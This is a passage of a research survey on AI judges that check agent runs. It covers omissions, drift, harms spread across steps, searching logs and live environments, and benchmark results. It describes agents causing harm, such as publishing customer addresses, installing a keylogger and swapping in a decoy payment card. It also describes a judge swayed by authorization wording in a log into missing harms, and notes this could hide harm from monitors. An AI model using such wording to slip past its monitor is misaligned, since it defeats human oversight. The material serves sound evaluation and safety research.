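#### Missing work

An agent can fail without taking a wrong step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* replays 596 failed customer-service runs and checks whether the goal was still reachable after each change the agent made. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had a step that made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer over to a person.

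If an agent leaves out something it had to do, every step it did take could still pass, and the any-failure rule would then pass the run. To notice the omission, a judge needs a list of what the agent had to do and a way to check it against the whole run. Rubric criteria provide both, so it may be better to divide the judge's work by requirement than by step when the question is whether the run succeeded.

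#### Repetition and drift

One failed search is normal, but a tenth identical one suggests that the agent is stuck. An agent can also drift from its plan even when each step follows sensibly from the one before. For example, it might plan to compare three suppliers, spend forty steps on the first one's website, and then recommend that supplier.

Simple programs can count exact repeats. To detect drift, a judge needs the plan and at least an outline of what followed. The framework's whole-agent checks are designed for both problems, but its results were mixed, with an F1 of 0.67 for wasted calls and 0.40 for errors in organizing the task.

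Length becomes a problem again in checks of the whole agent, because they have to cover everything the agent did. Madvil and colleagues write that their framework can handle a log of any length because each prompt is short. That may be true of most checks on single calls, but they don't explain how they fit the longest logs into a check of the whole agent.

#### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose an agent exports customers' addresses at step 12 to prepare a report. At step 40, it makes a folder public so that a supplier can download a logo. At step 70, it saves the report, which includes the addresses, in that folder. Each action could be part of the job, but together they publish private data.

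A judge that reads steps 61 to 80 sees only an agent saving a report. Overlapping segments wouldn't help unless the overlap was at least thirty steps. A developer could instead pass a short list of facts from one segment to the next, such as which folders are public, which files contain private data and what the user has allowed. The calls would then have to run in order, which would cause the delay that led Wang and colleagues to prefer a single call. If a fact was missing from the list, no later judge would have it.

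#### Errors that the agent repaired

A judge that sees only step 30 may correctly report that the agent deleted the wrong row, but the error may not matter for success if the agent restored the row at step 31. Agents often repair their mistakes, so a judge that ignores later steps will fail many successful runs. Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step procedure for Who&When has this weakness.

A repair doesn't always undo the harm. If the agent had emailed the addresses to a stranger and then deleted its copy of the message, the stranger would still have them. The partial verdicts should therefore record what went wrong and which file, account or person it affected, so that a later check can look for a repair and decide whether it was enough.

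## Can the judge look up what it needs?

A developer can store the full record of a run and let the judge open only the parts it needs. This works best when the judge can also inspect the files, databases and apps that the agent left behind, because they can hold facts missing from the record. Searching the record alone helps judges find errors in long runs, but it is less clearly useful for deciding whether a run succeeded. On that task, single calls to stronger models have done about as well.

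### How the loop works

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, distinguish two kinds of judge. An ordinary judge turns the run x and whatever context C the developer supplies into a verdict in one step, ŷ = J(x, C). An agentic judge works in rounds:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and finally ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is everything the judge has gathered by round t, π is its way of choosing the next check aₜ, and oₜ is what that check returns. The function u adds the result to the judge's notes, and g turns the final notes into a verdict. The definition covers more than lookup, since a check can also be reading another judge's criticism.

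For a long run, the loop usually looks like this:

1. The judge gets the task and an index of the run, with a line or two about each step.
2. It plans what to check.
3. It opens the steps that seem relevant to a check.
4. It writes down what it found, with the step numbers.
5. It uses these findings to choose what to open next, until it has settled every check or used up its budget.
6. It decides from its notes.

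In the quarterly business review task from OSWorld-Pro, the spreadsheet totals have to be formulas. The judge could search the index for steps that edited the totals, open step 32, see a SUM formula in the cell, and note it. It should then look for later steps that changed the same cell. If it finds none, it can move on to the chart.

The loop keeps each call short but doesn't always save tokens overall. Suppose a run has 300 steps of 2,600 tokens each, and the index takes 9,000 tokens. A judge that opens 25 steps has at most about 74,000 tokens in its context, compared with 780,000 for the full run. But if it opens them one at a time and rereads everything so far at each call, its 26 calls add up to about 1.08 million input tokens. Discounts for repeated input, or dropping old screenshots from the context, can lower the cost.

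A judge can search the stored record, for example by opening step 32, or query the environment itself, for example by opening the spreadsheet file and reading the cell. The data processing inequality doesn't limit a query to the environment, because it can return information that isn't in the record, such as a formula that no screenshot showed.

### Agent-as-a-Judge

The idea got its name from Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They had three coding agents build small AI projects, and three experts decided whether each project met its requirements, 365 in all. They then designed a judge with eight modules and added five of them one by one. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the experts' consensus about the work of one agent, OpenHands:

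| Modules | Agreement |
|---|---:|
| Ask whether the project meets the requirement | 65.0% |
| + a map of the project's files and how they depend on each other | 76.0% |
| + reading files | 82.2% |
| + locating the files that a requirement refers to | 90.4% |
| + retrieving passages from the trajectory | 90.2% |

Almost all of the gain came from inspecting the agent's files. Passages from the trajectory added nothing for OpenHands, but for the other two agents, access to the trajectory raised agreement from 88.5% to 92.1% and from 83.9% to 86.6%. Most requirements concerned what the code did or produced, so the files were the natural place to check them.

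The other three modules didn't help. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake could lead to others. The planning module was unstable, and the search module had little to search in projects of a few hundred lines. Zhuge and colleagues seem to have chosen the final combination on the same projects they report results for, so the 90% figure may be slightly too high.

An ordinary judge without the trajectory agreed with the experts 60.4% of the time on OpenHands. Rejecting every requirement would have done nearly as well, at about 57%. The ordinary judge cost almost as much as the agentic judge ($29.63 against $30.58 for all the projects), but it took 11 minutes instead of 118.

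### An index for coding runs

A judge that searches a record depends on how the record is indexed. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) arranges a coding run as a tree. A step that changes the code or the environment starts a new child node, while a step that only looks at something, such as a file or a directory, stays under the current node. A model writes a short summary of each node's purpose and outcome. The judge can then quickly see which version of the code the agent was looking at and open the steps behind a suspicious change.

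The judge's task is to find the steps that led to a failure. Li and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time. Their F1 scores for the first and last rows below are the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Those for the two middle rows are lower than that, perhaps because they average the F1 of individual runs. The recalculated columns use the same formula throughout:

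| What the model works with | Claude Sonnet 4, published | GPT-5, published | Claude Sonnet 4, recalculated | GPT-5, recalculated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw run files | 16.2 | 18.8 | 16.2 | 18.8 |
| A search loop | 19.2 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| + steps in a standard format | 28.1 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 30.7 |
| + the tree | 46.6 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 48.0 |

The search loop helps more than the published figures suggest, but the tree still makes the largest difference. Giving a judge search tools and a folder of raw logs may therefore achieve little. With Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the full system also used fewer tokens per run than the bare model (57,000 against 105,000).

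The model that writes the summaries may already do some of the judging. If it calls a wrong edit successful, the judge has less reason to open that step. The judges also made many errors even with the tree. More than half of the steps each model flagged were ones the annotators had not marked, and Claude Sonnet 4's F1 fell from 51.3 on easy runs to 38.7 on hard ones.

Sauron, a system Sanayei and colleagues tested on TRAIL, also searches the stored log, and it located more errors than a single call to the same model. Together with CodeTracer, this is fairly good evidence that lookup helps find errors, though both systems also organize the work in other ways.

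### Searching again for the root cause

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that judges often settle on a plausible cause before reading the evidence against it. They cite the investigation of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, in which people analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and each pass found evidence that earlier passes had missed.

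The judges had a record on disk and tools to search and read it. After a judge reached a first answer, its session continued for three more turns in one of two ways. One version only asked the judge to reconsider and verify its answer. The other, called Continual Search, told it to challenge the answer and look for evidence it had not examined. Both versions started from the same first answer, so comparing them separates the effect of searching further from the effect of merely thinking again.

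The table uses each collection's own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row. MegaRCA-Mix is a new set of 50 failed runs that includes configuration files and system logs as well as the trajectories.

| Runs | Median tokens | GPT-5.5: first answer | GPT-5.5: reconsider | GPT-5.5: search | Claude Opus 4.8: first answer | Claude Opus 4.8: reconsider | Claude Opus 4.8: search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
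| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| TRAIL (category F1) | 100,000 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| Deep-research runs | 39,000 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx, retail | 7,200 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Who&When, short runs | 2,400 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

Searching further helped the judge on long runs but hurt it on short ones. On a short run, the judge has already read nearly everything, so another request to challenge its answer mostly adds pressure to change it. GPT-5.5 (2026) lost about ten correct answers this way on the 126 Who&When runs.

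The TRAIL result is the most convincing. Raj and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) three more times, and searching beat reconsidering in every run, by 0.02 to 0.06 in F1. On the deep-research runs, each model gained only two more correct answers out of 33. On MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 did just as well when it was only told to reconsider.

In one MegaRCA-Mix case, an agent had to schedule an event, email a friend, and reschedule if the friend couldn't come. The judge at first blamed the agent for waiting only three seconds for a reply. On its third pass, the judge opened a configuration file and the console log and found that the agent had waited for the full 180 seconds of simulated time. The environment had never sent the reply, so the agent wasn't at fault.

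On this set, Claude Opus 4.8 had examined 70.5% of the important files after the first pass and 98.5% after the fourth. The first prompt showed it earlier judges' votes, which may have encouraged it to stop early. A judge that starts without them might gain less from the extra passes.

Extra search passes don't solve the problem of very long logs. When Raj and colleagues sorted the runs by size, scores fell as logs grew, with or without the extra passes. In the longest third of MegaRCA-Mix and of the deep-research runs, the extra passes didn't improve scores.

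Four passes over a TRAIL log with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.43, compared with $1.59 for one. Taking the majority of four independent answers cost $6.52 and lowered the F1 to 0.430. A developer who can pay for more than one pass should therefore continue the same search rather than start independent ones, at least when much of the log remains unread. The software can record which steps and files the judge has opened, and stop asking for further passes once the judge has seen nearly all of them.

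### Querying the live environment

*AJ-Bench* tests what a judge gains from tools and a live environment. Its 516 runs cover web research and tasks involving files, databases and office documents. For all but the web research, the software replays the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state, which the judge can then explore. The same model also judges the runs without using tools.

This table shows F1 as a percentage. The "pass all" column shows the F1 a judge would get by passing every run, calculated from the published error rates.

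| Work | Runs | Pass all | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek V3.2, tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Files | 129 | 62 | 60 | 68 | 60 | 73 |
| Databases | 100 | 64 | 66 | 67 | 66 | 73 |
| Presentations | 42 | 67 | 45 | 76 | 58 | 83 |
| Text documents | 24 | 67 | 48 | 72 | 70 | 79 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 67 | 64 | 82 | 70 | 80 |

Access to the environment improved every score, and the gains on office documents were mostly large. This may be because the benchmark supplies these runs as raw actions, and a judge given mainly a list of clicks can hardly tell what the slides look like. Access would probably help less if the record included every screenshot.

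On file and database tasks, the scores are less impressive when compared with those of a judge that passes every run. Even with tools, DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) wrongly passed 49% of the failed file runs and 57% of the failed database runs. Tools don't help every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 70 to 63 when it had them.

The design of the loop also matters. *AJ-Bench* reports that ReAct, a second design, also consistently outperforms judging without tools, but in its own table GPT-5-mini scored 51 on broad web searches with ReAct and 61 without tools.

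#### VeriCUA on live machines

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can explore either a live machine or a recording. It first looks around, for example at which apps and databases exist, and then writes a list of requirements. For each requirement, it chooses checks such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database.

The software rejects any finding that doesn't cite a check that took place. It also labels the evidence. A file's contents can prove that an edit was saved, but the agent's statement that it saved the edit cannot. The run succeeds if the evidence confirms every mandatory requirement and fails if the evidence refutes any of them. Otherwise, the judge abstains.

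The table compares it with a judge that sees only the final screenshot and with a checking program that a model writes for each task. All use Gemini 3 Flash, and abstentions count as "fail".

| Benchmark | Final screenshot: accuracy (FPR) | Written program: accuracy (FPR) | VeriCUA: accuracy (FPR) | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% (15.4%) | 82.4% (16.9%) | 90.5% (7.7%) | 82% |
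| OSWorld | 73.4% (27.9%) | 75.9% (25.9%) | 79.5% (13.9%) | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% (24.8%) | 76.9% (21.7%) | 86.4% (5.4%) | 70% |

VeriCUA passes far fewer failed runs than a judge that sees only a single screenshot, but that is a weak baseline. The agent also failed 76.3% of the ScienceBoard tasks, so a judge that always answered "fail" would be about as accurate as the written program.

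A more useful test varies only what VeriCUA may inspect on the live phone. When it could inspect only the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of the AndroidWorld runs, and its accuracy was 77.0%. When it could also read files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82%, and its accuracy rose to 90.5%. In both cases, it wrongly passed 3 of 41 failed runs. Every additional correct verdict relied on a file or an app's stored data.

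In one of these runs, the agent had to queue songs in a certain order in a music app. VeriCUA read the queue from the app's database and correctly passed the run, while the other two judges marked it as a failure. Wang, Gu and colleagues had found a similar run in which no screenshot showed the queue, so searching the recording could not have shown whether the agent succeeded.

#### VeriCUA on recordings

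The evidence for searching a recording is weaker. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested VeriCUA on OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, and on its 284 hardest runs. In the main comparison, it beats three other judges that use the same model. A table in the appendix gives a different picture, because it includes the benchmark's own judge, which makes a single call and by default sees the last five screenshots:

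| Judge | Hard runs: accuracy | Hard runs: balanced accuracy | All runs: accuracy | All runs: balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VeriCUA, Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| Single call, Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Single call, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 68.6% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| Single call, Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 89.7% | 90.0% |

With the same model, lookup helped on the hard runs but made almost no difference to accuracy overall. A stronger model reading five screenshots did about as well on the hard runs but better on the full set. VeriCUA also used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per recording, about ten times as many as the three other judges together.

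VeriCUA often can't reach a verdict by searching a recorded run, so it falls back on one from a single call made before the search. Of the 625 OSReward runs that this first call judged to be failures, the search independently confirmed only 179. But those confirmed verdicts were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the first call alone. Searching a recording may be most useful for picking out verdicts that a developer can trust.

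Better records also help. Adding the text outline of each page to the screenshots let VeriCUA decide 75% of web runs, up from 33%, although its overall accuracy stayed at 80.0%.

VeriCUA's accuracy on AndroidWorld was 94.3% from recordings and 90.5% on live phones, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the two tests treat undecided runs differently and appear to use different sets of runs. The experiment that adds file and database access on the same phones is much better evidence that live queries help.

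### Harm in the record and in the environment

Besides the trajectory judge and the end-state judge described earlier, Setia and colleagues tried a third harm judge that had access to both sources. All three used the same model and definitions of harm. The table adds a combination that flags a run if either of the first two judges does.

| Judge | Harms caught: file system (of 44) | Harms caught: browser (of 22) | Harms caught: desktop (of 61) | False alarms: desktop (of 86) |
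|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trajectory only | 30 | 5 | 41 | 6 |
| Environment only | 39 | 21 | 39 | 14 |
| One judge with both | 40 | 20 | 42 | 14 |
| Either of two separate judges | 41 | 21 | 47 | 15 |

Access to the environment helped the judge a great deal on the browser tasks, where the log may not show what a click changed. In one task, the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's, and the trajectory showed only that it had written something. On the desktop tasks, the judge did slightly better with the trajectory alone, because some of the harms left no trace in the environment.

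Setia and colleagues write in their abstract that the judge with both sources missed more harms than the judge with only the environment. That is true of the browser tasks, where the difference was one run, but on the file-system and desktop tasks the judge with both sources missed fewer.

The judge clearly searched less when it had the trajectory as well as the environment. On the 150 desktop runs, it averaged 12.6 tool calls with both and 24.1 with only the environment. It may have needed fewer calls because the trajectory showed where to look, or it may have accepted the agent's account too readily. In at least one case that fits the second explanation, the judge found a harm involving a payment card when given only the environment but reported none when it also had the trajectory.

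Two separate judges caught 109 of the 127 harms and one judge with both sources caught 102, for about 1.7 times the cost. Both options raise many false alarms. In the earlier example of 5 harmful runs in 1,000, a false alarm rate of 15 in 86 would mean about 170 false alarms.

### Where lookups go wrong

#### The judge doesn't suspect anything

A judge that chooses what to open needs a reason to look for a problem, while one that reads the whole run may notice it by accident. In a case from *AJ-Bench*, an agent had to fix a neural network layer that expected the wrong number of inputs, but it made an unrelated edit instead. The judge opened the file and spent most of its effort analysing that edit, but never checked the faulty layer's dimensions.

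A list of requirements gives the judge something to look for, but it can also narrow the search. VeriCUA's instructions tell the model not to add requirements that the task doesn't imply, so an unrelated change to the phone's settings could easily go unchecked. The instructions do require exact counts, so VeriCUA detected that an agent had recorded three videos instead of one.

To catch harm, a developer can give the judge a list of checks it must make in every run. A program can also compare the environment before and after the run and show the judge every difference.

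#### It stops too soon

In CodeTracer, GPT-5 stopped searching earlier than Claude Sonnet 4 and used about half as many tokens. It was more precise (45.0% against 40.5%) but found fewer of the faulty steps (51.5% against 54.9%). In *AJ-Bench*, DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher when it was allowed more turns, and the gains were largest when the limit was low.

A judge can also run out of budget before it answers. In another *AJ-Bench* case, the judge searched for a file the agent should have created, found it didn't exist, and wrote that the agent had failed. But the recorded verdict was "pass", perhaps because the judge ran out of budget before giving a final answer and the software picked up something the judge had written earlier. A search that ends without a clear verdict should count as an abstention.

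#### It mistakes an intermediate error for the final state

A search for "error" will also find failed attempts that the agent later repaired, so a judge that reads only the failure may fail a good run. It can just as easily pass a bad run if it reads a correct step and misses the later one that undid it.

None of the four systems' evaluations measures how often this happens. VeriCUA addresses part of the problem by recording whether a screenshot comes from before or after an action, and not accepting one from before as proof that the action worked. A judge should also look up the last step that touched the file or setting in question.

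Even a judge that can inspect the live environment can be wrong if it looks too early. In one harm test, the agent installed a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, but the judge missed it because it inspected the machine before the keylogger had taken effect.

#### Text in the log sways it

A trajectory includes text that the agent or the user wrote, and some of it may make a harmful action sound acceptable. Setia and colleagues kept a harmful action and its result the same and changed only the task's wording. When the task asked the agent to confirm that it had complied, a judge that read the trajectory caught 4 of 6 harmful runs. When the same request came with a long statement that the work was authorized, that judge caught 1 of 6. A judge that saw only the environment caught all 6 in both cases.

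With so few runs, the drop could be chance (p of about 0.24), but the judge's explanations are consistent with a real effect. For 27 of the 31 harms it missed on the file-system and browser tasks, the judge mentioned that the action was authorized, routine or in line with instructions. Nobody checked whether these reasons decided the verdicts. Someone could still try this to hide harm from a judge, because it requires only a change to the prompt.

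#### It finds the evidence and misreads it

*AJ-Bench* sorted the mistakes DeepSeek V3.2 made when judging without reasoning. In each kind of work, at most 22% came from failing to use a tool or using the wrong one. In the rest, the judge misread what a tool returned or drew the wrong conclusion from it. These categories aren't clearly separate, since the benchmark counts the unchecked layer in the neural network as a misreading.

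Another of its cases is clearer. An agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but left one copy of each behind. The judge compared every file and found the seven remaining copies. It considered the strict reading of the task, under which the run had failed, but found the agent's interpretation "defensible" and passed the run.
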